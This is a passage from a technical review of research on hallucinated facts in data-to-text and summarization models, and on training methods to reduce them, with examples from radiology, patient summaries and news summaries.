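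| Errors in the training set | Original | Cleaned, 2019 | Enriched, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from the text | 10,931 | 23 | 1,262 |
| Added in the text | 10,028 | 4,475 | 25,570 |
| Wrong value | 9,290 | 5,795 | 4,172 |

The 2019 script removed almost all of the missing facts but only about half of the added ones. Its "cleaned" training set still has roughly one added fact for every seven or eight descriptions. Some of the remaining errors reflect a difference in convention, because Toyama and colleagues treat "cheap" and "less than £20" as different values and the script does not. Even so, the fully cleaned condition used data that had almost no omissions but still contained ungrounded facts.

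Toyama and colleagues also fixed over 3,700 typos, removed about 1,500 duplicate pairs, and replaced prices such as "£23" with the range in the input, "£20-25". The last change removes figures that are more exact than the input supports. They did not train a system on the cleaned data, so its effect on output is unknown.

Researchers still use the 2019 version. In *XQDT*, Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026) treat it as correctly matched data for training a model that detects errors in generated text. They found that added facts are much harder to detect than missing ones. When they prompted GPT-5.1 to list the errors in altered pairs from WebNLG, it scored 81.7 out of 100 (F1) on missing facts and 18.0 on added ones. A checker can look for missing facts by comparing each input fact with the text, but it has no list of added facts to look for. Their own fine-tuned models scored 67 to 82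 on added facts, well above GPT-5.1's score but still below their own scores on missing facts.

Some systems add unsupported facts more often than they leave facts out. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), six specialists checked outputs for 100 WebNLG inputs. Fine-tuned BART stated unsupported facts in 40% of its outputs and left something out in 25%. For Llama 3.3, which the researchers prompted without fine-tuning, the figures were 5% and 6%.

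## Does deleting unsupported text work for medical reports and news summaries?

Deleting unsupported text from the training data has also reduced hallucinations in chest X-ray reports, hospital summaries and news summaries. The effect depends heavily on how thorough the cleaning is. Most of the studies counted unsupported medical statements, people's names or references to earlier scans, so only a few of their results concern numbers.

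### References to scans that the model never saw

A radiologist reading a chest X-ray usually compares it with the patient's earlier ones and may write that the heart's size is unchanged. A program that generates reports often receives only the new image, which makes the comparison ungrounded in the same way as a statement about a basketball team's winning streak.

Most of this research uses MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays with their reports. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched the reports for 18 words that often signal a comparison, such as "unchanged" and "stable". They found at least one in 76% of the reports. This figure somewhat overstates the share of reports that make comparisons, because a word like "change" can also describe a finding, as in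 "degenerative changes in the spine".

In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues trained a network called RadTex to write reports from single images. A program that searches for set phrases found references to earlier studies in 43.0% of RadTex's reports. The researchers used the same program to delete sentences with such references from the training reports, then retrained the network from scratch. References to earlier studies in the generated reports fell by 99.8%.

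Clinical accuracy fell by 4.0%, measured by an F1 score that compares the medical conditions in the generated report with those in the radiologist's. The researchers do not state whether the 4.0% is relative or in percentage points. Their final model, which also trained on cleaned reports, scored 0.289 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that is the score after the drop, the earlier score was about 0.30 if the loss was relative, or about 0.33 if it was four points, which would be a loss of about an eighth.

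The 99.8% figure also misses some references to earlier scans, because the program that filtered the reports and then counted the remaining references searched only for "prior" and "compar". Sample reports from the final model still contain phrases such as "stable" and "again seen", and one contains the claim that fluid in the lungs "has worsened and has not decreased". The experiment is strong evidence that a network stops writing phrases that have been removed from its training reports, but it does not show that the network stopped making comparisons with scans it had never seen.

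### Rewriting sentences or deleting single words

Deleting a whole sentence can also remove a finding that is visible in the image. For example, one report describes large collections of fluid around both lungs that have "decreased since previous", and only the quoted comparison is ungrounded. Quigley and colleagues suggest that rewriting such sentences could reduce the loss of accuracy.

Ramesh and colleagues had already tried two more precise methods. They edited 103 reports by hand to remove comparisons, and used about 80% of them for development and the rest for testing. In the first method, a classifier flagged sentences with comparisons and GPT-3 rewrote them. In the second, a network labeled each word "keep" or "remove", and a program deleted the words labeled "remove".

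Word deletion had an F1 score of 0.84, and rewriting with GPT-3 had a score of 0.56. But the score compares the words each method removed with the words people removed, so it penalizes GPT-3 for rephrasing a sentence even if the new version is correct. GPT-3 failed to remove "Comparison is made to the prior study" from one report, and word deletion sometimes left fragments without a verb, such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours."

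Word deletion was also cheaper. The researchers estimated that rewriting the whole collection with GPT-3 would cost $92,000, or $16,560 for only the flagged sentences. They therefore used word deletion on all 226,759 reports, which cut the number of comparison words from 259,376 to 82,074. Some of the remaining words were harmless, but many probably still referred to earlier scans.

The researchers then retrained a system that selects existing reports or sentences to match an image instead of writing new ones. They tested it against reports from which a radiologist and two medical students had removed all comparisons. Its scores for clinical similarity rose by about 1 to 6%. The researchers did not count the references to earlier scans in its output, but a count would reveal little about learning because this kind of system can't output a sentence that is no longer in its collection.

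In *RA-RRG*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea with newer models. Llama-3.1-70B extracted short phrases from the training reports and left out comparisons. A trained component then chose the phrases that fitted a new image, and GPT-4o turned them into a report. Of the systems compared, this one scored highest for correctly reported conditions (58.5) but lowest on BLEU (8.0, against 10.2 to 15.4 for the others). The test reports still contained comparisons, which the system could not match, and GPT-4o's wording probably lowered the BLEU score too.

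The alternative is to supply the missing information, as Thomson and colleagues did for basketball. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) describes a system that receives clinical context along with the image, because comparisons with earlier studies are appropriate when those studies are available.

### Preference training in place of cleaning

In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether cleaning the data was enough or whether the model also had to learn from bad examples. They started with a model trained on the original MIMIC-CXR reports, then had GPT-4 edit about 20,000 of those reports line by line. GPT-4 removed lines with no information about the current image and rewrote lines that were partly comparisons with earlier exams,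 so that "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present".

One version of the model continued with ordinary training on the edited reports. Three others used direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of texts. Here each pair consisted of an edited report, which the model should prefer, and the original. The loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(β · (gain for the edited report − gain for the original report))

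where each gain is the change in the report's log-probability since the start of this training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The model can lower this loss by making the edited report more likely or the original less likely. Ordinary training has no term that directly penalizes the original.

The three versions differed in how much weight they gave to lines that were the same in both reports. The table gives the results on the test set. The researchers counted comparisons using a list of terms that radiologists helped compile. RadCliQ combines several automatic measures to predict how many errors a radiologist would mark in a report, so a lower score is better.

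| Further training | Lines with a comparison, per report | Reports with a comparison | RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 51.6% | 1.39 |
| Ordinary training on edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 1.01 |
| Preference training, all lines equal | 0.42 | 27.4% | 1.34 |
| Preference training, unchanged lines at half weight | 0.28 | 20.9% | 1.42 |
| Preference training, changed lines only | 0.39 | 25.2% | 1.36 |

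Preference training cut the number of lines with comparisons by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, while ordinary training on the edited reports hardly changed it. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone can't solve the problem.

Their own counts suggest a different explanation. GPT-4 missed many comparisons, and the edited training reports still had 23,169 lines that referred to earlier scans, or 1.17 per report. The model trained on them wrote 1.28 per report. The close match may be partly luck, because the model had written far fewer comparisons than radiologists do even before the editing. But the edited reports contained nearly as many comparisons as the model already wrote, so ordinary training on them could do little to reduce that number. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the RadTex result, where the filter removed every sentence with the chosen phrases.

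It does show an advantage of preference training, which worked even though the cleaning was poor. Each pair shows the model exactly what to avoid, and the comparisons that GPT-4 missed matter less because they appear in both reports.

A radiologist or a trainee also checked the reports for 33 patients without knowing which model had written them. The ranking was similar, with 0.97 lines per report before preference training and 0.30 to 0.52 after it. The version with the fewest comparisons had the most reports with a serious error, 85% compared with 64% for the starting model. With 33 reports per model, that difference could be due to chance.

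The study also supports the explanation for why BLEU fell in Wang's basketball experiment. After preference training with equal weights, the score for single words fell from 0.239 to 0.203 against the original test reports. Against test reports that GPT-4 had edited, which contained fewer comparisons, it fell only from 0.253 to 0.239, so more than half of the apparent loss disappeared.

None of these studies counted invented numbers. The closest basketball equivalent to what they did count is a claim about recent form, because both depend on events before the one in the input. The studies are good evidence that cleaning can suppress claims about earlier events, which Wang's main measure didn't cover.

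### Hospital summaries for patients

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, removed a wider range of unsupported statements. They used records from a Boston hospital in which a doctor had written a short summary for the patient. The input was the section describing the hospital stay, but doctors often add details to the summary from elsewhere in the record or from conversations.

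Two sixth-year German medical students who also worked in a hospital marked the unsupported or contradicted statements in 100 of the doctors' summaries. They worked separately and then agreed on a final version. They did not count general medical advice, such as a reminder to take medication as prescribed, as an error. They found 286 errors. Only seven were unsupported numbers, while 52 were unsupported medical conditions and 34 concerned medications.

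The researchers then made clean copies of the 100 summaries by deleting each marked statement or replacing it with a fact from the input. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 once on the originals and once on the clean copies. They also gave GPT-4 five examples in its prompt, from either the originals or the clean copies. The same two students marked the models' summaries for 20 new patients, shuffled to hide which model had written each one.

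| Model | Examples | Hallucinations per summary | Key facts missing | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 | 98 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 | 96 |
| GPT-4 | 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 | 151 |
| GPT-4 | 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 | 159 |
| GPT-4 | None | 0.45 | 0.82 | 165 |

Llama's hallucinations fell by 40%, from 2.60 per summary when it trained on the originals to 1.55 when it trained on the cleaned copies. Its summaries did not get noticeably shorter or leave out more key facts. The rate of 2.60 was close to the doctors' own 2.86, as one would expect from imitation. Many of the hallucinations must have other causes, since 1.55 per summary remained after cleaning.

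The evidence for the improvement is weaker than it looks from the averages, because the counts varied widely from patient to patient. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations puts the difference at about 1.5 standard errors, which is too small to rule out chance. Both versions summarized the same patients, so a paired comparison, which this calculation doesn't make, could be more precise. Hegselmann and colleagues call GPT-4's change from 0.70 to 0.40 marginal. GPT-4 did about as well with no examples as with five clean ones.

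In one made-up case, the record includes a suggestion to increase the patient's metformin, a diabetes drug, but gives no amount. The version of Llama trained on the originals wrote that the patient should increase it "to 1000mg twice a day". The version trained on the clean copies gave no dose and wrote that the patient should see a doctor about the diabetes medication. Instructions with a specific dose are common in real summaries, and a doctor who wrote one would have known the dose, but the model had learned to write them without that information.

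Across the 20 real patients, unsupported numbers fell from three to none, and unsupported statements about medications fell from nine to one. The drop in unsupported numbers is in the expected direction, but three cases are too few to support a conclusion. The drop in medication errors is more convincing, though the published categories do not show how many of those errors involved doses.

Cleaning by hand was slow. Each student spent 30 hours marking the 100 original summaries and another six hours agreeing on the result. The researchers tested GPT-4 as a replacement, but its best F1 score on these summaries was only about 20 out of 100. It found four of the seven unsupported numbers but only 14% of the unsupported conditions.

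As with BLEU, word overlap gave a misleading ranking. An older network trained on about 80,000 original summaries had the highest overlap with the doctors' texts, but the students rated GPT-4's summaries as clearly more consistent with the input than those from a version of that network.

### A repeat with newer models

Kuthpadi Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on the same task. They compared the released model with a version fine-tuned on doctors' summaries and a version given preference training. For the last version, an automatic checker flagged medical terms in the model's own summaries that the input did not support. The model revised those summaries, and the researchers trained it to prefer the revisions. Clinicians then counted the errors without knowing which model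 had written each summary.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | All hallucinations | Unsupported | Contradicted | Unsupported numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 29 | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on doctors' summaries | 57 | 50 | 7 | 0 |
| Preference training | 15 | 7 | 8 | 0 |

Fine-tuning on the doctors' summaries nearly doubled hallucinations, and the whole increase came from unsupported statements. Contradictions hardly changed in any version. This fits the explanation that models learn to add unsupported facts by training on reference texts that contain them, because a general loss of accuracy should have increased contradictions too. Fine-tuning also raised the fluency rating from 4.05 to 4.53 out of 5.

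The study is only indirect evidence about cleaning, because the researchers did not fine-tune a version on cleaned summaries. It also has no result for numbers, because none of the three versions produced an unsupported one, but unsupported medications rose from one to eight after fine-tuning. GPT-5, a newer model that the researchers only prompted, still had 36 hallucinations, though the clinicians rated its summaries as more relevant than the released Llama model's.

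### Tracing invented names in news summaries

The medical researchers looked for unsupported text directly in the training data. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, started with a model's mistakes and worked back to the examples that had probably caused them. They fine-tuned BART on summaries of *New York Times* articles. In 18% of its own summaries, it named a person who did not appear in the article. Their method has four steps:

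1. They picked 20 of these summaries at random and corrected the names by hand.
2. They took two copies of an early version of the network and briefly trained one on the 20 corrected summaries and the other on the 20 faulty ones.
3. They measured how well each copy predicted every example in the training set, and gave the example a score:

   score = loss after training on corrections − loss after training on errors

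A high score means that the example is harder to predict for the corrected copy than for the faulty one, which suggests that the example encourages the error. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest. They used it to find examples like the high-scoring ones in the whole training set, deleted those, and trained BART again.

The comparison with a corrected version is essential. In a separate test, the researchers planted false place names in a training set, for instance by changing "London" to "Belfast" in some summaries. Their method found these with a score of 96 out of 100. It scored 86 without the classifier, and 18 when they also left out the corrected versions.

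The newspaper-summary experiment compared the method with an oracle filter, which deletes every training summary that names a person missing from its article. The table also includes TracIn, an older tracing method, and ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score.

| Filter | Examples deleted | Summaries with an unsupported name | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.05% | 44.54 |
| Oracle | 23,000 | 7.14% | 44.94 |
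| Tracing from 20 corrections | 20,000 | 11.90% | 43.82 |
| Tracing from 20 corrections | 50,000 | 5.24% | 42.51 |
| TracIn | 20,000 | 17.16% | 43.16 |
| TracIn | 50,000 | 17.86% | 41.16 |

Deleting 20,000 examples chosen by tracing cut the share of summaries with an unsupported name by 34%, and deleting 50,000 cut it by 71%. The oracle cut it by 60%. Deleting 50,000 examples chosen by TracIn made almost no difference, so a smaller training set does not by itself explain the improvement.

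Tracing beat the oracle only by deleting more than twice as many examples, and it lowered ROUGE-L by about two points. Some of the extra examples it deleted were probably useful. The oracle is also imperfect, because it relies on software that sometimes misses names. The same software counted errors in the output, which may have favored the oracle. Even so, 7% of the summaries generated after the oracle's deletions contained an unsupported name. Either the software had missed many faulty examples, or the model also invents names for other reasons.

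Ladhak and colleagues also tried the method on the restaurant descriptions that Dušek and colleagues had cleaned. Starting from only five corrected errors, they reduced the slot error rate from 6.08% to 2.76%. Deleting every pair that the hand-written cleaning script would have changed reduced it to 1.43%. BLEU rose in both cases, from 33.8 to about 35. The researchers did not report added and missing facts separately, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from fewer invented facts.

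The newspaper experiment measured only people's names, and numbers would be harder to filter. A program can usually tell whether a person's name occurs in an article, but a number may occur there with a different meaning. For example, 11 could refer to Dwight Howard's shots or to the games he missed. A simple search would therefore miss many unsupported numbers. Tracing does not need such a search, but the researchers did not test it on invented numbers.

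*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) includes a separate count of quantity errors in summaries. The researchers trained four models, including versions of LLaMA and DeepSeek, to prefer summaries that several automatic measures rated more consistent with the source. They discarded pairs of summaries on which the measures disagreed, which removed 27 to 37% of the data. ChatGPT then sorted the remaining errors by type, and quantity errors were mostly less frequent than after ordinary fine-tuning. The counts depend on ChatGPT's judgement, and the experiment changed the training method rather than deleting unsupported text from the references.

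## Can noisy data be kept and its effect suppressed?

Deleting unsupported text reduced hallucinations in most experiments so far, but when Filippova trained an encoder-decoder on only the cleanest fifth of WikiBio, a corpus of Wikipedia biographies, precision hardly improved. She got much better results by keeping all the data and marking each example with its noise level. Others have kept the noisy text but ignored parts of it during training, or trained models to avoid deliberately faulty versions.

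### Why the cleanest fifth was not enough

To find the cleanest pairs, Filippova measured the share of each sentence's words that do not occur in the infobox. The table compares the network trained on the 20% of pairs with the lowest share to the same network trained on all pairs, and to two networks that used noise tags. PARENT, unlike BLEU, checks the output against the infobox as well as the reference.

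| Training data | BLEU | PARENT precision | PARENT recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 41.0 | 75.9 | 42.0 |
| Cleanest 20% | 31.9 | 76.3 | 37.7 |
| All pairs, tagged by word overlap | 36.5 | 79.5 | 40.9 |
| All pairs, tagged by language model | 36.1 | 78.5 | 40.3 |

The filter may have removed too much data. It left about 117,000 of 583,000 training pairs, and biographies cover so many occupations and countries that the network may have seen too few examples of each. The remaining sentences may also have been unusually short, because short sentences are less likely to contain extra facts. A network that learns from short sentences writes short ones, which lowers both recall and BLEU.

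A third possibility is that the noise score was poor. It rates the sentence "Ozren Nedoklan was a Yugoslav footballer and manager" as very noisy because the infobox has no occupation field. But the infobox lists his clubs and his years as a manager, so a reader can infer both occupations.

The network with word-overlap tags helps to separate these explanations, because its cleanest tag marked the same fifth of the data that the filtered network was trained on. If those sentences were too short or badly chosen, the tagged network should have learned the same faults from them, but its precision and recall were both about three points higher than the filtered network's. The loss of data is therefore probably the main cause of the filtered network's lower scores. Filippova did not train a network on a random fifth of the data, which would have tested this directly, and nobody rated the filtered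 network's sentences by hand.

Filtering may do less harm when the model has already learned to write from other text. In *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters on BBC news summaries in 45 languages. They used another model to check whether each article supported its summary. The share that passed ranged from 28% in Punjabi to 69% in Japanese, and filtering removed more than half of the data in most languages. Even so, both filtering and a two-tag version of Filippova's method made the summaries more faithful than ordinary training.

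Aharoni and colleagues also found that the ordinary model's summaries were most faithful after 3,600 training steps, while their word overlap with the references peaked after 15,000. This fits the earlier derivation, in which longer training brings the output closer to what the writers wrote, including their unsupported facts. Stopping early is another way to limit the effect of noise, but researchers who use word overlap to decide when to stop will stop too late.

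### Scoring the noise in an example

Filippova's first score is the one she used for filtering:

overlap noise = 1 − |W_y ∩ W_x| / |W_y|

where W_y is the set of words in the sentence and W_x the set of words in the infobox. The second compares two networks. One predicts each word from the infobox and the preceding words, and the other, a plain language model, has only the preceding words. The score is

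language-model noise = (1 / |y|) · Σ [ŵₜ ≠ yₜ and p_LM(yₜ) > p_table(yₜ)]

where |y| is the length of the sentence, yₜ is its actual word at position t, and ŵₜ is the word that the network with the infobox predicted. The bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A word therefore counts as noise if the network with the infobox guessed wrongly and the plain language model gave the actual word a higher probability.

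Filippova's example is a sentence of the form "first-name last-name is a french writer", with an infobox that lists the profession but not the nationality. Suppose that the two networks give these probabilities after "is a" (the numbers are invented):

| Next word | Language model alone | Network with the infobox |
|---|---|---|
| writer | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| french | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The network with the infobox predicts "writer", but the actual word is "french", and the language model gave "french" a higher probability than this network did, so "french" counts as noise. If none of the other five words count as noise, the score is 1/6, or 0.17. Only the two names and "writer" occur in the infobox, so the overlap score also counts "is" and "a" as noise and comes to 0.5.

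The second score has the advantage of allowing paraphrases and simple inferences, and it gives the sentence about Nedoklan a noise level of zero. But it may work badly for invented streaks. If the table has no bearing on the number in "won 6 of their last 7", the derivation implies that two well-trained networks will give that number the same probability. Whether the score counts it as noise would then depend on small accidental differences between the networks. Filippova tested the method only on biographies.

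### Tagging the examples

The method needs no change to the network itself:

1. Score every training pair and sort the pairs into five groups of equal size.
2. Put one of five tags in front of each infobox to show its group.
3. Train on all the pairs in the usual way.
4. When generating text, always use the tag for the cleanest group.

Training still rewards the network for predicting unsupported facts, but the network can now learn that these facts are common after some tags and rare after others. It learns grammar and vocabulary from all five groups.

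Filippova had people rate the output for 200 test infoboxes, with three ratings per sentence. The raters accepted facts that follow from ordinary background knowledge and often chose "mostly faithful" for inferences such as a nationality based on a birthplace. The last row is for a different method, confident decoding.

| System | Fluent | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Infobox cells covered |
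|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90% | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Word-overlap tags | 93% | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Language-model tags | 96% | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |
| Confident decoding | 95% | 68% | 92% | 4.1 |

Both kinds of tag made the sentences much more faithful, even though BLEU fell by four to five points. Filippova concludes that greater faithfulness need not reduce coverage, which is true of the language-model tags. The word-overlap tags produced more sentences that were fully faithful, but the output was slightly shorter and conveyed slightly less information. The ranking of the methods depends on whether "mostly faithful" sentences count as successes.

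*Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (2023) applies the idea to networks of linked facts. It uses three tags and assigns them with BARTScore, a measure based on a pretrained language model.

### Ignoring single words

A tag describes a whole example, but most noisy sentences also contain supported facts. Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Facts*, argue that dropping whole examples is impractical for WikiBio, where most references contain something extra. Their method, confident decoding, instead gives each word a score:

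confidence = A + (1 − A) · P_B

A estimates how much the network draws on the infobox when it writes the word. P_B is the probability of the word according to a separate language model that mainly learns the standard phrases of biographies. A word gets a high score if the network draws on the infobox to write it or if it belongs to a standard phrase.

One infobox, for a man called Frank Lino, gives his date and place of birth and the caption "FBI surveillance photo". An ordinary network called him a criminal defense attorney, although his reference describes a member of a crime family who became an informant. With invented but typical values, the scores work out as follows:

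| Word | A | P_B | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| born | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Brooklyn | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| attorney | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

During training, the program randomly keeps or skips each word of the reference, and is more likely to keep words with high confidence scores. The network trains on the kept words, and the scores improve as the network does. During generation, the program also raises the probability of words with high confidence scores. The new network's text about Frank Lino ended after describing him as an American.

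People judged 500 sentences from each system. The share judged faithful rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, while the share of the infobox covered fell from 39.4% to 37.8% and BLEU fell from 41.1 to 38.1. The judges also accepted facts that appeared only in the reference, so these percentages are not comparable with Filippova's.

Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, label the words before training. Their program scores each noun, adjective and number 1 if it occurs in the table, and otherwise by how often it appears alongside the same table entries in the rest of the corpus. It then averages the scores within each statement and labels statements averaging below 0.4 as unsupported. Compared with human labels for 300 sentences, its labels were correct for 87.5% of words, but it found only 60% of the unsupported ones.

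The network has three parallel decoders, for content, hallucination and fluency. During training, the content decoder is active when the next word is supported, the hallucination decoder is active when it is not, and the fluency decoder is always active. During generation, their weights are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, so what the hallucination decoder learned has little influence.

Rebuffel and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on references from which they had deleted the unsupported words. Human raters compared the results on WikiBio:

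| Text | Fluent or mostly fluent | Fully factual | Infobox cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 98.7% | 32.0% | 4.47 |
| Unsupported words deleted | 93.5% | 86.1% | 4.07 |
| Three decoders | 99.6% | 76.6% | 4.46 |

Deletion gave the most factual sentences, but they were short and sometimes said very little, such as "wayne r. dynes is a professor". When applied to noisy references from ToTTo, deletion often left fragments as training text. Only 29% of the sentences from the network trained on this text were at least mostly fluent, compared with 91% for the three decoders. The ToTTo percentages are all multiples of 1/34, so the raters probably saw very few sentences, but this gap is too large to be chance.

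Other methods leave training unchanged and intervene only while the model generates text. *PrefixNLI* (2025) uses a separate model to estimate whether the source supports the text so far plus each possible next word, then lowers the probability of words that score 0.5 or less. Duong and colleagues tested three older methods of this general kind on Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning it on ToTTo. None changed the model's faithfulness score of 46.4 by more than 0.2 points.

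### Ignoring examples with a high loss

Loss truncation, the method that Kang and Hashimoto proposed, needs no noise labels. It relies on their finding that headlines with unsupported facts have a higher average loss than other headlines. Training has three stages:

1. The network first trains on all the examples. Its early losses say little about noise, and even a faulty headline can teach it grammar.
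2. The program then records the losses of the last 10,000 examples and works out a cutoff from them.
3. From then on, it sets the loss of every example above the cutoff to zero, so the network no longer learns from it.

When training a headline generator, Kang and Hashimoto ignored the 60% of examples with the highest loss. Only about 35% of the headlines contained facts missing from the source text, so they must also have ignored more than a third of the supported ones. Crowd workers rated the resulting headlines 3.79 on average for factual accuracy, compared with 3.51 for the best ordinary system and 3.63 for the human headlines. But the generator also produced many candidate headlines and chose from the 10% with the lowest loss. Some of the gain may come from that selection, since there is no accuracy rating for a system that only ignored high-loss examples in training.

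*On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* reports that many expert summaries in Cochrane, a collection of medical reviews, contain the sentence "The evidence is current to" followed by a date that the input lacks. BART learned to write the sentence with wrong dates. The researchers counted how many outputs contained a date, number, name or medical condition that was not in the source. In one version of loss truncation, they based the cutoff only on the loss for such words.

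| Training | Cochrane | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.3% | 68.1% | 76.9% |
| Loss truncation | 42.7% | 58.8% | 72.6% |
| Truncation by names, numbers and similar words | 20.6% | 61.3% | 75.5% |
| Unsupported sentences deleted | 42.1% | 32.0% | 70.0% |
| Examples with unsupported words deleted | 37.1% | 66.7% | 69.3% |

The narrower cutoff worked best on Cochrane, where unsupported names, numbers and similar words had an average loss of 1.59, compared with 0.33 for supported ones. It also lowered the overlap score ROUGE from 37.6 to 21.8, so the summaries may have lost useful content too. On XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries, the unsupported words had the lower average loss, so a cutoff based on loss could not separate them from the supported ones.

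Deleting sentences worked best on CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries usually have several sentences. It kept 285,160 of 287,113 examples, whereas deleting whole examples kept 187,465. All the figures come from single training runs.

### Training against faulty versions

SCOPE, the method of Duong and colleagues, generates faulty texts to compare with the references in preference training. It takes most words of each faulty text from the fine-tuned model, but at random points it takes a word from the original model, which is not given the input. The resulting text is fluent but departs from the input in places.

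In SCOPE, about 40 to 60% of the words in the faulty text have to come from the original model. With fewer, the faulty text is too similar to the reference, and training lowers the probability of both until the model starts to repeat itself. With more, the two texts are so easy to tell apart that the model learns little. On ToTTo, SCOPE raised Llama-2-7B's faithfulness score from 46.4 to 51.9. On XSum, a different faithfulness score rose from 56.3 to 65.1, but ROUGE fell from 34.9 to 27.6.

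SCOPE always treats the reference as the preferred text, whether or not the input supports it. If a basketball report mentions a winning streak that the input doesn't support, training could therefore make such claims more likely. The XSum result suggests that the method can still help when many references are noisy, probably because the faulty versions depart from the input even more than the references do. For the X-ray reports, by contrast, GPT-4 removed many of the unsupported comparisons from the preferred text before preference training.

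In *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to judge whether each word in a summary was correct. The summaries contained deliberately inserted errors, such as "October" for "November". Training changed only a small set of added weights. The researchers then removed the part that outputs the judgements, kept the other changes, and had the models write summaries as usual.

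Across 11 summarization datasets that the models had not trained on, this method gave the best average faithfulness, ahead of ordinary fine-tuning, preference training and other word-level methods. Training only on correct words worked clearly worse than training on a mix of correct and faulty ones. Judging whole summaries instead of words did not bring similar gains. However, Qwen3-8B improved even when the labels were random, which is hard to explain. The inserted errors also came with exact labels, which ordinary noisy references do not have.

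### Choosing between the methods

*Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) compares several of these methods on long hospital summaries, in which 59% of the reference sentences contained unsupported material. The first column below gives the share of the output's medical terms that the source does not support. The second gives the share of the reference's supported terms that appear in the output.

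| Treatment of the references | Unsupported terms | Supported terms included |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 48.2% |
| Noise tags | 36.5% | 49.0% |
| Loss truncation | 36.3% | 47.4% |
| No training on unsupported terms | 33.8% | 47.7% |
| Noisy summaries deleted | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Unsupported sentences rewritten | 3.8% | 54.0% |

Here filtering worked much better than tagging, the reverse of Filippova's result. One likely reason is that a long summary usually mixes supported and unsupported sentences, so even the cleanest group contained many unsupported terms. The tags also used only word overlap, while the filter counted unsupported medical terms too. The researchers suggest that loss truncation did not undo what the network learned in the first stage, when it trained on all the data.

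Rewriting did best by a wide margin. The researchers corrupted supported sentences, trained a model to restore them from the patient's notes, and used it to rewrite the unsupported ones. A clinician who compared summaries for ten patients saw a smaller difference. On a five-point scale, average consistency with the notes was 1.5 with the original references, 3.2 after filtering and 3.5 after a slightly freer form of rewriting. Fluency fell from 3.9 to 3.3 with filtering but was 4.0 with rewriting. Rewriting lowered coherence from 3.5 to 2.7.

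| Method | What it needs | What it may lose | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A good noise detector and enough clean text | Examples, coverage, or fluency if it leaves fragments | Noise in separate sentences, or a pretrained model |
| Tagging | A noise score and a group of mostly clean examples | Some coverage | Short texts that vary in how noisy they are |
| Reweighting by loss | No labels, but noisy examples must have a higher loss | Correct but unusual examples | Noise that is hard to predict |
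| Reweighting by word | Labels or scores for words, and often a modified network | Some coverage | Sentences that mix supported and unsupported facts |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse texts, and extra training | Overlap with the references | Fine-tuned language models, if the preferred texts are mostly supported |

RotoWire is difficult for tagging because the average report has about five ungrounded sentences, and few reports are likely to be clean throughout. Word-level methods suit such reports better in principle, but Rebuffel and colleagues warn that their labels may not work for tables made up mainly of numbers, because the labeling program relies on which words and table entries occur together. Wang's matching rules, written for these tables, could supply more reliable labels. None of these studies tested word-level methods with Wang's rules or measured invented winning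 streaks.

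## Do large language models pick up invented numbers from fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can make a large language model start inventing numbers. In a financial experiment from September 2026, a model that almost never made up an amount of money did so in more than four fifths of its summaries after training on about 1,000 examples. That experiment doesn't show whether the training texts contained unsupported amounts. Other recent studies changed the training texts and found that unsupported claims in them lead to more unsupported claims in the output, but these studies did not report numbers separately from other claims.

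### Invented amounts in financial summaries

In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to write like a financial analyst. They trained one version on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, including summaries, lists of key points and lists of risks. They also trained a second version on 500 questions and answers about financial concepts and 2,000 calculation exercises, in addition to the financial writing.

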